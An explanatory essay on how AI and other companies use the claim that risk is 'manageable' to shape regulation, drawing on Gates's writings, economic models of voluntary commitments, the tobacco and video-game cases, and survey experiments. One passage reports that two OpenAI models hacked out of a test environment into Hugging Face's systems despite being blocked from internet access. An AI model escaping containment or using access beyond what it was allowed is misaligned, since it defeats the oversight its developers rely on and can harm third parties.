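# The claim that AI risk is manageable: how companies use it to shape regulation, and what social media's record on teenagers shows

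## What the claim that AI risk is manageable says, and what companies ask for with it

Companies that sell a new technology often answer a safety controversy with the manageable-risk claim, which is that the product's dangers are real but known and controllable, and that the rules should therefore be light, flexible or designed by the industry itself. Social media companies have made this claim about risks to teenagers. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now make it about chatbots and about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a well-known statement of the underlying idea in a July 2023 blog essay titled *The risks of AI are real but manageable*.

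### Gates in 2023 and in 2026

Gates gave three reasons for his optimism. First, many of AI's problems have precedents. The first car crash came soon after the first cars, and society responded with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws instead of a ban. Second, AI can help to control its own dangers, for instance by detecting deepfakes (fabricated audio or video) or by finding flaws in software before criminals do. Third, lawmakers can adapt old laws and add new ones, as they did when fraud moved online. Gates opposed the temporary halt to new AI work that some people had proposed, arguing that criminals would not observe it.

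His claim is narrower than the title suggests. It covers only risks that are already present or close, and leaves out any future AI able to learn every subject or task. He wanted governments to build up expertise, legislate on deepfakes, and consider a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He did not ask for light rules, as companies usually do when they call AI risk manageable.

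In a memo published on 26 August 2026, Gates was far more worried and gave up much of each theme. In an abridged reprint, *Guest essay*, he calls analogies with past innovations "misleading" because nobody has experience of a technology that spreads so fast or that can think and move like a human. He writes that attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses, and that no existing institution suits the task. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) lists his main fears as vanishing jobs, better-equipped criminals and stunted child development. Gates himself compared the risks to children with those of social media. In extracts published by an Italian newspaper as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), he lists compulsive use, poor sleep and cyberbullying among the harms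 that AI could amplify, and urges readers not to wait another generation before taking them seriously.

Gates was blunter in interviews. He saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). In a New York Times interview, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he dismissed self-regulation with "No, thanks!" and said that technology executives worry in private but keep quiet for fear of losing investment. His claim about the executives rests on his own account of private conversations, though he knows many of them.

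Gates's change of mind shows that his earlier conclusion rested on three premises: that the precedents fit, that defence keeps pace with attack, and that existing law can be extended to cover AI. "Manageable" is a fair word if all three hold, but he no longer believes any of them. A change of mind by one person, however well informed, proves little about how dangerous AI is.

### Three statements in one

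When a company says AI risk is manageable, it claims that the danger is limited and known, claims that it can control that danger, and asks for certain rules on that basis. Either claim can be true when the other is false, and the rules can be wise or unwise whether or not the claims are true.

A company may know a danger well and still fail to control it. Pringle reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had hacked their way out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had evidently foreseen that models might misuse internet access, since it had tried to block these two from it.

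A company can also control every danger it has listed and still miss others. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because, unlike the older ones, they neither burned nor poisoned people. Manufacturers had controlled those two dangers, but in 1974 scientists warned that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

Even if the statements of fact and of competence are both true, the request does not follow from them. By the 1960s carmakers knew that seat belts saved lives and how to fit them, and US regulators treated this as a reason to require belts in new cars from 1968. Where a company can control a danger cheaply, a legal duty to do so costs it little. The request can also be right when the reassurance is wrong. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends restraint in lawmaking mainly by arguing that legislatures cannot gather the scattered,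 practical knowledge that good technology rules would need, and that general law on fraud, contract and injury already covers most of the harm. Someone could accept that argument and still think AI very dangerous.

Companies can do all of this in good faith. Engineers who have fixed many faults have some reason to expect that they will fix the next one, and Gates seems to have meant what he wrote in 2023. But a company can be right or wrong about its safeguards whether or not it is sincere. Internal documents help show what the company believed, while outside tests are needed to establish whether the safeguards worked.

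### Denying harm, and warning of it

Claiming that a risk is manageable is different from denying it. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and good research was enough to show they were wrong. A company that calls a risk manageable has already admitted the harm. More evidence of harm does not refute its claim, because the company can add each finding to the list of problems it is working on. Only evidence about how far the danger extends, or whether it can be controlled, counts against the claim.

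A company may instead warn that its own technology could be gravely dangerous and ask government to act. People linked to the same company can send both messages within weeks of each other. Kelly noted in *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can't handle* that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed a one-sentence statement in late May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gates's reassurance followed in July.

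A company's interests can't be reliably inferred from its tone. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that talk of catastrophe can support licences, thresholds based on computing power and costly compliance procedures, which large laboratories can afford but small rivals may not. The paper acknowledges that whether a given warning has that effect depends on how lawmakers write the rule.

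### The rules companies ask for

Companies facing a controversy seldom ask for no rules at all. They ask for particular ones, and the same few forms recur.

- Delay. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to postpone central duties of the EU's AI Act by two years. In the United States the usual reason for waiting is competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) names this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and disputes it on national-security grounds.

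- Voluntary codes. These are a form of self-regulation, in which a company or an industry sets and polices its own rules. In September 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House pact on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Morally binding" means that no court can enforce it. Outsiders cannot always read such a code either: the White House completed a separate voluntary framework for testing models in August and had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

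- Disclosure in place of limits. Gates's 2023 essay has a mild example, the principle that customers should always know when they are dealing with an AI. The user learns what the product is, and the company remains free to supply it.

- Narrow definitions. The unreleased White House framework covers closed models only and leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This comes from Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Sorting systems by risk can have a similar effect: *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that regulators can satisfy the public by banning a few alarming uses while leaving whatever they class as low-risk almost alone.

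- Duties for parents or other firms. Meta has backed bills that make Apple's and Google's app stores, instead of each social media app, check users' ages and obtain parents' consent. Utah passed the first such law in 2025.

- Limits on liability. The standing example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. Plaintiffs therefore tend to attack a platform's design instead of its content, and lawyers dispute whether the section protects text that a company's own chatbot writes.

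- Federal preemption, meaning a US federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. By Gao's account, OpenAI wants several large states to pass similar AI safety laws and Congress then to adopt that common standard in place of state rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong.

A rule that suits a company may still be a good rule. App stores may be better placed than a hundred separate apps to check a child's age, and one strict national law could protect more people than a dozen weak state laws. Whether such a rule is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. A voluntary audit is better than no audit, but worse than a compulsory one that it prevents.

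### Framing and regulatory capture

Companies win such rules partly through framing, which means stressing certain aspects of a problem so that some responses look more reasonable than others. Gates's comparison of AI to the early automobile is one example. People who think of AI this way will look for the equivalent of seat belts and speed limits, and will hardly consider not using it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats such pictures of the future as forces that steer government agendas, funding and regulation.

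*Regulating AI* (2026), an analysis of reports by US state legislative committees, found that policymakers consistently presented AI as a transformative technology whose dangers regulation could remedy. For example, committees reduced the problem of biased algorithms to a requirement for risk assessments. They rarely discussed slowing or refusing AI, and they gave industry voices disproportionate weight. This is good evidence that this view is common among lawmakers, but weaker evidence that they got it from companies, since legislators have their own reasons to think the rules they write will work.

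Regulatory capture goes further than framing. *Brainrot* (2026) defines it as the process that directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups, usually the regulated industry. Dickinson explains that it can happen in technology because agencies lack specialists, and even a good specialist does not know how a product behaves in use, so officials ask the companies. The companies describe their own practices as best practice. Officials then write those practices into the rules, and competitors with fewer resources or different designs struggle to comply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

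Dickinson sees regulatory capture as a reason to pass fewer new laws. Someone who fears the same companies could just as easily conclude that regulators need larger staffs and sources of knowledge outside the industry. Lawmakers can also choose light rules on their merits, so a light rule does not prove capture.

### Where rules come from in the United States

American institutions make their decisions separately, so a company that persuades one may still have to persuade the others. Congress can pass national laws that override state laws, but it moves slowly. Its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The drafts often trade one provision for another. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft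 from June that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models.

The main federal statute on children online, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), is much older. It requires an online service to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows the child is under 13. It leaves out teenagers, and it governs data collection more than product design.

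State legislatures usually act sooner than Congress, and companies then face different duties in different states, which is why preemption matters so much to them. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue without a new statute, under general consumer-protection law, and often jointly. A settlement can impose detailed design rules. For example, on the day of Gates's memo, Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on AI transition* also reported a multibillion-dollar Meta settlement over child safety that included daily time limits for teenagers.

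Juries decide many private lawsuits over injuries. A verdict binds only the parties, but similar companies can use it to estimate what the next case may cost. In these lawsuits, plaintiffs can use a company's claim that AI risk is manageable against it. Plaintiffs who allege negligence generally have to show that the company could foresee the harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. A company that has told lawmakers it knows the danger and can control it has conceded part of what they have to show.

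### Does the claim ease regulation or provoke it?

The claim that AI risk is manageable could help or hurt a company that wants to avoid regulation. It may calm lawmakers or give them an alternative to passing a law. But it may also confirm that the harm is real and lead critics to reply that if companies can control the danger, the law should require them to. If the safeguards fail, the company's past statements may also look like deception.

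Counting cases will not settle whether reassurance prevents regulation, because companies offer it most when regulation is already likely. In an invented example, 100 controversies are grave and 100 are minor. Reassurance lowers the share that lead to laws from 60 to 40 per cent among the grave ones and from 10 to 5 per cent among the minor ones. But companies offer it in 90 of the grave cases and only 20 of the minor ones. Laws then follow 37 of the 110 controversies with reassurance, about 34 per cent, and 14 of the 90 without it, about 16 per cent. Someone who compared only those totals would conclude that reassurance roughly doubles the risk of regulation.

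It is as easy to make the opposite error and overestimate the claim's influence. Companies that call a risk manageable also lobby, fund campaigns and hire former officials, so a bill may fail for reasons unrelated to what they said about safety. Counting the laws passed also misleads, because a company may have succeeded when a strict bill passes in a milder form. To isolate the claim's effect, a researcher has to vary the claim while holding the severity of the scandal and the lobbying constant, or work out case by case what lawmakers would have done without the claim.

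## When voluntary action should hold off regulation: models, cigarettes and video games

Economists have built several formal models of forestalling, which means acting voluntarily to make a law less likely. In a model, they can change what a company does and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible in a real scandal. The models deal more with voluntary commitments (public promises of self-restraint that no law enforces) than with reassuring statements. But the two usually go together, because a company that calls a risk manageable needs to point to something it is doing about it.

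### Doing just enough to keep opponents at home

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out the standard model. Firms in a polluting industry first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers who suffer from the pollution see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organising for a law. If they organise, both sides lobby, and the legislature sets a binding standard that reflects the pressure from each. Otherwise, the voluntary level stands.

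The firms decide how much to clean up by predicting whether consumers will campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth $50m to consumers and a successful campaign for it would cost them $30m, leaving them $20m better off. If the firms voluntarily clean up enough to give consumers $20m of that benefit, a law would add only $30m, which is what the campaign would cost. Consumers would then have no reason to campaign, so the firms do this much and no more. If campaigning cost $45m, the firms would need to provide only $5m of benefit, and if it cost more than $50m, they would provide none.

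The idea comes from the theory of how an established firm keeps competitors out of its market. Such a firm normally makes the newcomer's prospects worse, but Maxwell and colleagues point out that in this model the industry keeps its opponents out of politics by making them better off. Voluntary effort should therefore rise and fall with the threat of a law. In the paper's data on toxic releases in the United States, firms cut their releases more in states where conservation groups had more members, as the model predicts. Those states may differ in other ways too, so this is only supporting evidence.

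Consumers need not lose from the arrangement. In the example, they end up $20m better off with or without a law, while the firms avoid a costlier standard and nobody pays for a political fight. As Lyon explained in *Green firms bearing gifts* (Regulation magazine, 2003), if the voluntary effort disappoints, citizens can still use the resources they saved to press for a law.

That conclusion depends on consumers being able to see how much the firms have done. If they mistake a $5m clean-up for a $20m one, they do not organise, and they lose $15m. They must also be able to organise later at about the same cost, and the firms must keep up the effort after the threat has passed. The manageable-risk claim matters most for the first condition, because firms use it to tell the public how good their safeguards are, and they gain if the public overrates those safeguards.

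Voluntary action can also lead to regulation, particularly when one company acts alone. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest maker of the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. It was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes, and governments learned from its promise that a ban would cost less than they had feared. In 1990 they tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out. DuPont gained more from this than any other company. Companies that act together usually want to avoid a law, but a single leader may want one that its rivals will find harder to meet.

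Lyon is more sceptical of voluntary programmes that governments run. In the United States, these tend to appear after officials have tried and failed to pass something stronger. The Clinton administration, for example, gave up its proposed energy tax in 1993 and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. If an industry expects a mild programme to follow the defeat of a bill, it has more reason to spend money on defeating the bill.

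### Regulators and companies that wait for each other

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add a third player and let the players act over time. The players are a firm, an activist and a regulator. At any moment the firm can adopt permanent self-regulation, the activist can start or end a costly boycott, and the regulator can impose a rule. Imposing a rule has administrative costs, so the regulator would prefer the firm to regulate itself.

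This preference saves public money but also causes delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the harm costs the public $10m a month and that a rule would cost $60m to write and enforce. Waiting another month costs $10m but saves $60m if the firm acts in that time, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that exceeds one in six. The firm profits from every month without restraint, and will give that up only if the regulator seems likely enough to act. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other while the harm continues.

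Whether firms or activists benefit depends on whether the regulator is a serious threat. Without an active regulator, a firm restrains itself only to prevent or end a boycott, so activists gain from being able to boycott and firms lose. With an active regulator, firms gain because they can restrain themselves to escape a public rule, and activists are worse off than if firms had no such option. A campaigner can therefore have good reason to oppose even a genuine voluntary programme.

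Competition also matters. Egorov and Harstad argue in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective* (LSE USAPP, 2018), a summary of their own research, that boycotts work where customers can easily switch. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage tank at sea, sales at Shell's German stations fell by 40 per cent at one point. Boycotts of Nestlé over its marketing of infant formula lasted more than a decade and achieved little until regulators stepped in. On this reasoning, customers can put little pressure on an industry with a few dominant companies and no close substitutes, so any pressure has to come from government.

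This model depends heavily on the commitment being "permanent." A real company can drop a commitment once lawmakers have lost interest, and the public may then have waited for nothing.

### Pledges that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the best theoretical case for voluntary commitments in AI. In its model, pairs of developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. At each step a developer can work safely, which costs money, or cut corners, which is free and faster (1.5 times as fast in the main runs). The first to finish takes the prize, and developers who tie share it. A developer that cuts corners may cause a disaster and lose all it has gained. Developers copy strategies that do well.

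The outcome depends on the probability of disaster, *p*, and on how much faster unsafe work is, *s*. When the prize is large, two developers who both cut corners do better than two who both work safely if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or equivalently if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But cutting corners spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a developer who beats a careful rival takes the whole prize instead of half. At *s* = 1.5 these thresholds are 1/3 and 7/9. Developers face a dilemma when *p* is between the two thresholds, because they would all do better if everyone worked safely, yet cutting corners still spreads.

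Punishing all unsafe work can solve the dilemma, but when *p* is below 1/3, it also suppresses risk-taking that is beneficial in the model. Regulators rarely know early on how large *p* is. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers choose whether to promise each other to work safely. Developers who refuse to promise are not punished, but those who promise and then cut corners are slowed down. The other developer may impose this penalty, losing some speed itself, or an outside institution may do so.

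When *p* is low, developers who openly refuse to promise safe work come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the winning strategy is to promise, work safely with others who promise, punish those who cheat, and cut corners against anyone who refuses, so that refusing brings no head start. At higher risk, most developers work safely without any promise. The scheme gives good results across the whole range without the regulator having to estimate *p*.

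It works because developers lose by breaking a promise. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers who promise and then cut corners survive. The model also assumes that partners notice every broken promise, and it includes only developers' gains and losses. In the model, a disaster ruins the developer who caused it and hurts nobody else, so "beneficial" risk-taking means beneficial to developers. If bystanders' losses were included, society would want safe work at lower values of *p*.

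If an institution punishes people for breaking a promise, only the decision to sign is voluntary. Signing the White House pact of September 2026 is also voluntary, but any penalty for breaking it would have to come from outside the courts, for example from customers or the other signatories.

The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental commitments. Lyon, in Regulation, says the programme's main aims included regaining the public's trust and forestalling government intervention, and quotes a past president of the association who called it the industry's "franchise to operate". In those years the programme had no serious penalties for members who fell behind, and the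 management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members had reduced their pollution no faster than comparable companies outside it.

### What happens if the programme turns out to be empty

None of these models focuses on the risk that outsiders may discover that a voluntary programme does little. This risk matters a great deal in practice, and an invented example shows how much depends on it.

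Suppose a strict law would cost a firm $1,000m, and the chance that it passes is 50 per cent. The firm can run a voluntary programme for $200m. If the programme keeps its reputation, the chance of the law falls to 20 per cent. If someone exposes it as empty, the chance rises to 90 per cent, because lawmakers have a scandal and no longer trust the firm. Let *q* be the probability of exposure. With the programme, the chance of the law is 0.2 + 0.7*q*, so the law's expected cost to the firm changes from $500m to $(200 + 700*q*)m. The expected saving, before paying for the programme, is $(300 − 700*q*)m.

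| Probability of exposure (*q*) | Chance of the law | Expected saving | Saving minus the $200m programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $300m | $100m |
| 0.1 | 27% | $230m | $30m |
| 1/7 (about 0.14) | 30% | $200m | $0 |
| 0.3 | 41% | $90m | −$110m |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 50% | $0 | −$200m |
| 0.6 | 62% | −$120m | −$320m |

The programme saves the firm more than it costs only if *q* is below 1/7. If *q* is between 1/7 and 3/7, the programme still makes the law less likely but costs more than it saves. Above 3/7, it makes the law more likely than if the firm had done nothing.

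A cheaper programme, costing $20m with the same effects, would pay for itself up to *q* = 0.4, so a firm can accept a higher *q* when it spends less. But cheaper programmes are also more likely to be empty gestures. A firm can reduce *q* by spending on real safeguards and letting outsiders check them, because this leaves less to expose.

The timing of exposure matters even more. Suppose that exposure is certain but comes only after 20 years, and that no law passes before then. If the firm discounts future costs at 7 per cent a year, a $1,000m cost in 20 years is equivalent to about $258m today. If the law then has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the expected cost of the programme and the law together is about $433m in today's money, compared with $500m if the firm does nothing now. An empty programme can therefore save the firm money even when exposure is certain, provided the exposure comes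 late enough. But companies cannot choose when that happens, because internal papers may emerge through a lawsuit decades later, or an employee may copy them within a few years, as happened with Meta's research on teenagers.

### Cigarettes: forty years of promises

On 4 January 1954, after experiments with mice had linked tobacco to cancer, American tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It appeared in more than 400 newspapers and aimed to reach an estimated 43 million people, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in an archive of industry papers at the University of California, San Francisco. The fourteen companies and trade associations that sponsored it declared, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health", but they also made voluntary commitments to cooperate closely with public health officials and to pay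 for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

Tobacco companies presented the filter as a way to control the risk of smoking. Bernstein, a law professor who writes on addictive technology, describes how they marketed filtered cigarettes as the healthier choice and then used stronger tobacco to restore the flavour, which kept tar and nicotine close to their old levels.

Denial became harder in January 1964, when the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, published a committee's finding that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men", as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* recounts. The companies adopted a voluntary advertising code that year. They did not avoid legislation, but the law Congress passed in 1965 was weak and blocked stronger ones. It required a mild warning on cigarette packs and, for several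 years, stopped federal agencies and the states from requiring one in advertisements.

From the 1980s the industry also ran programmes to discourage young people from smoking. These came closer to the manageable-risk claim, since the companies admitted that children's smoking was a problem and offered to help solve it. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, studied formerly secret documents and concluded that the companies had started the programmes to forestall legislation. The programmes' materials presented smoking as a choice for adults and left out its health dangers.

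*Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (UCSF, 2002) summarises an analysis of nearly 500 documents. In a 1991 paper, Philip Morris proposed to judge its youth initiatives by whether legislatures introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and more laws that favoured the industry. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, had its lobbyists rate the programmes as a legislative tool. In one document, the institute expressed the hope that stressing adult choice "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry". The researchers found no company study of whether the programmes reduced smoking.

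*Harmful Marketing* describes a related campaign, supposedly meant to help parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, collected endorsements from doctors and legislators, and used it to reassure politicians that they did not need to act. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, says that the companies also increased their marketing while such programmes ran, and opposed tobacco taxes and smoke-free laws.

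The case rests on the companies' own written test of success, not on the opinions of Landman, Ling and Glantz, tobacco-control researchers who wanted the companies out of youth prevention altogether. The documents are much weaker evidence that the programmes worked. A lobbyist may rate a programme highly because it helps them get access to lawmakers, and a bill that failed might have failed anyway.

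By 1997 Philip Morris faced lawsuits from many states and a bill in Congress that would have raised tobacco taxes, restricted advertising and fined companies for failing to reduce youth smoking. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* reports that the company set up a youth smoking prevention department several months before the 1998 settlement, with a budget of $100m a year. A former senior marketing executive ran it. The Senate dropped the bill in June 1998, but the industry had also lobbied and advertised heavily against it, so the department's contribution to that outcome is unknown.

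The states continued to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 state attorneys general. The companies agreed to pay about $206bn over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, close the Tobacco Institute and put millions of internal documents online. In 1999 Philip Morris began a large image campaign. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* describes tobacco companies' programmes of this kind as attempts to prevent legal and regulatory action. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009. Philip Morris supported that law, much as DuPont had welcomed the end of chlorofluorocarbons, while its main competitors opposed it.

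Exposure did help to bring the industry down, but mostly exposure of what the companies had known about nicotine and disease. Landman, Ling and Glantz published their study of the youth programmes four years after the settlement. Forty-four years passed between the Frank Statement and the settlement, and 55 before Congress acted in 2009. The popularity of smoking and the tobacco states' influence in Congress also contributed to the delay. Still, a company that weighs costs as the firm in the invented example does could conclude from that record that the promises had been worth making.

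### Video games: a rating system and a constitutional shield

In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games, especially *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game with gory finishing moves, and *Night Trap*, which used filmed actors. Sega had introduced its own age ratings, while Nintendo relied on censoring its games. The two companies' executives attacked each other in front of the senators. In February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, but made clear he would prefer the industry to act first.

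Within months, the leading companies founded a trade association, which set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994 to give games age ratings, including "Mature" for players aged 17 and over. Lieberman's bill went no further. As in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, lawmakers made a credible threat and stopped once the industry had given them most of what they wanted. The console makers came to require a rating for every game on their machines, and large shops refused to stock unrated ones, so few publishers could afford to stay out.

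For several years the ratings did little to stop children from buying Mature-rated games. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 into shops to buy them, and they succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts. The FTC also found that publishers had aimed the marketing of 83 of 118 such games at children under 17. It repeated the shop test and published the results. Children succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts in 2001, 69 per cent in 2003, 42 per cent in 2006, 20 per cent in 2008 and 13 per cent in 2011.

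The steepest falls came when the industry was under the most pressure. In 2005 players found a sexual scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had left hidden on the disc, and the ESRB, which had not known about it, changed the game's rating to "Adults Only". In 2005 and 2006 six states, including California, Illinois and Michigan, passed laws against selling or renting certain games to minors. The voluntary ratings that had satisfied Congress in 1994 did not stop these states from legislating.

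Federal judges blocked all of these laws, and the Supreme Court settled the matter in 2011 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. California's law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent video game to a minor. The Court struck it down by seven votes to two, ruling that the First Amendment protects games as speech and that a state may restrict such speech only for a compelling reason. The majority found that California's research showed correlation, not causation, and that the measured effects were small and no different from those of cartoons.

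Relying on FTC findings, the majority also reasoned that the industry's rating system already kept most children from buying violent games by themselves, and that the remaining gap was too small to justify a law. Justice Breyer, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion from the figures because a fifth of the young shoppers still managed to buy the games, and nearly half did at one large chain. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model doesn't include courts, but here voluntary action helped the industry after the law had passed, by making it look unnecessary.

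This success was limited to what the ratings measured. Many games now sell "loot boxes", which are packages of random virtual items. Bernstein notes that when the FTC examined them, game makers answered that players choose to spend the money. In 2020 the ESRB introduced a label that tells parents when a game sells random items but does not stop the practice.

### What separates the two cases

Cigarettes and video games differ most plainly in the evidence of harm. By 1964 a government committee had found that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and the industry had to hold off regulation with promises while deaths mounted. There was no comparable finding against violent games in 1994 or 2011. A modest programme may be a reasonable answer to a modest or uncertain harm, so what looks like the games industry's skill in forestalling regulation may partly be lawmakers, and later judges, responding sensibly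 to weak evidence.

Both industries acted together, so participation explains less than one would expect from the models. Their members had made different commitments. A publisher that ignored the ESRB lost access to consoles and shops, whereas a cigarette company could sponsor a school booklet and go on selling as before. The tobacco companies also had far more to lose if their voluntary measures succeeded. A shop that refuses to sell a Mature-rated game to a 15-year-old may still sell it to the parent, but most smokers start young, so a youth programme that worked would have deprived the companies of their future customers.

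Outside checks probably made the ratings more effective. Six years after the ESRB began, most children could still buy games it had marked as unsuitable. That share fell after a public agency, the FTC, started measuring it with a test the industry did not control. The FTC did not test whether the ratings were accurate or whether the games did any harm, but it gave lawmakers and judges a figure they could trust, which nobody had for the tobacco companies' youth programmes.

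The Constitution may be the main reason video games escaped the kind of regulation that cigarettes did not. A state can tax cigarettes, ban their sale to minors and fine shops that break the ban, but the First Amendment stopped states from doing much the same with violent games. The games industry might therefore have avoided such laws even with a weak rating system, a protection tobacco companies would have lacked however good their programmes to prevent youth smoking were.

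With only two cases, nobody can tell which of these differences decided the outcome, since nearly all of them favoured the games industry. Both cases are also famous because of how they ended, and choosing famous cases leaves out the industries whose voluntary programmes nobody remembers. The evidence is uneven, since lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to publish their private reasons and the game companies have never had to do the same. The verdict on tobacco also depends on the date, because in 1990, after 36 years of promises, it would have looked like a success. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz avoided some of these problems in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by running experiments on voters, activists and officials.

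## Experiments and surveys on whether reassurance lowers demand for rules

Malhotra and colleagues asked voters, activists and government officials whether they wanted strict environmental laws, and then whether they would still want them if companies acted voluntarily.

### Modest promises against strict laws

The researchers surveyed two groups of activists, two samples of officials and a sample of the US public. The Audubon Society, an American bird-conservation group, emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers to its political alerts, and 2,374 people completed the survey in late 2013. The other activists had signed an online petition in July 2013 urging Congress to act on climate change.

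On each issue, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz first gave people the arguments for and against a strict law and asked whether the government should pass it. Then they told people to suppose that every company in the industry had taken a voluntary step, and repeated the question. In another scenario, half the companies took the step and the other half did nothing. Some people read about a modest step and others about a deep one. The researchers based these levels on existing law and on what companies were already doing (*Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018).

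| Issue | Law in the question | Modest voluntary step | Deep voluntary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sale | No fishing in 20% of the waters where they live | No fishing in 40% |
| New cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 | At least 50 |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonicotinoid insecticides, which may kill bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales to growers of crops that attract bees |
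| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds might be at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

Some of the modest steps would have changed very little. US rules already required new cars and light trucks to average 38 to 39 miles per gallon by 2020, close to the modest pledge of 40, although the pledge applied to every car rather than the average. The farmers' training went only slightly beyond the safety labels that the law already required. Shoppers can learn from a label that food is genetically modified, but labeling doesn't change the food itself.

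Even so, Malhotra and colleagues found that relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for the strict law. The effect was strongest when every company took part.

People may have had a good reason to respond this way. If wind companies voluntarily prevent 60 per cent of bird deaths, a ban can prevent only the other 40 per cent, but the country would still lose as much clean power. Someone who narrowly favoured the ban beforehand might sensibly oppose it afterwards. Consumers in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model reason the same way when they decide not to organise. The response to food labels is harder to defend on these grounds, because a person who fears that modified crops will disrupt the environment gains nothing from a label.

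Full participation matters only partly because it does more good. If every wind company cuts bird deaths by 25 per cent, total deaths fall by 25 per cent. If half the companies, with half the turbines, cut them by 60 per cent, total deaths fall by 30 per cent, which is slightly better for birds. But when half an industry declines to act, people learn that goodwill has not been enough, and the companies that did act bear a cost that their competitors escape. A law is the obvious way to bind the rest. With tuna, partial participation is also nearly useless for the fish, because other boats can move into the waters that the first group has left.

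Depth is harder for the public to judge. Each person in the experiment read about both "all companies" and "half of them" and could compare the two, but read about only one level of effort. A voter who hears that manufacturers will use 30 per cent recycled plastic cannot tell whether that is a lot without knowing that most used less than 10 per cent at the time. Activists and officials are more likely to know such figures, so a company has more reason to offer a deep programme to them than to the general public.

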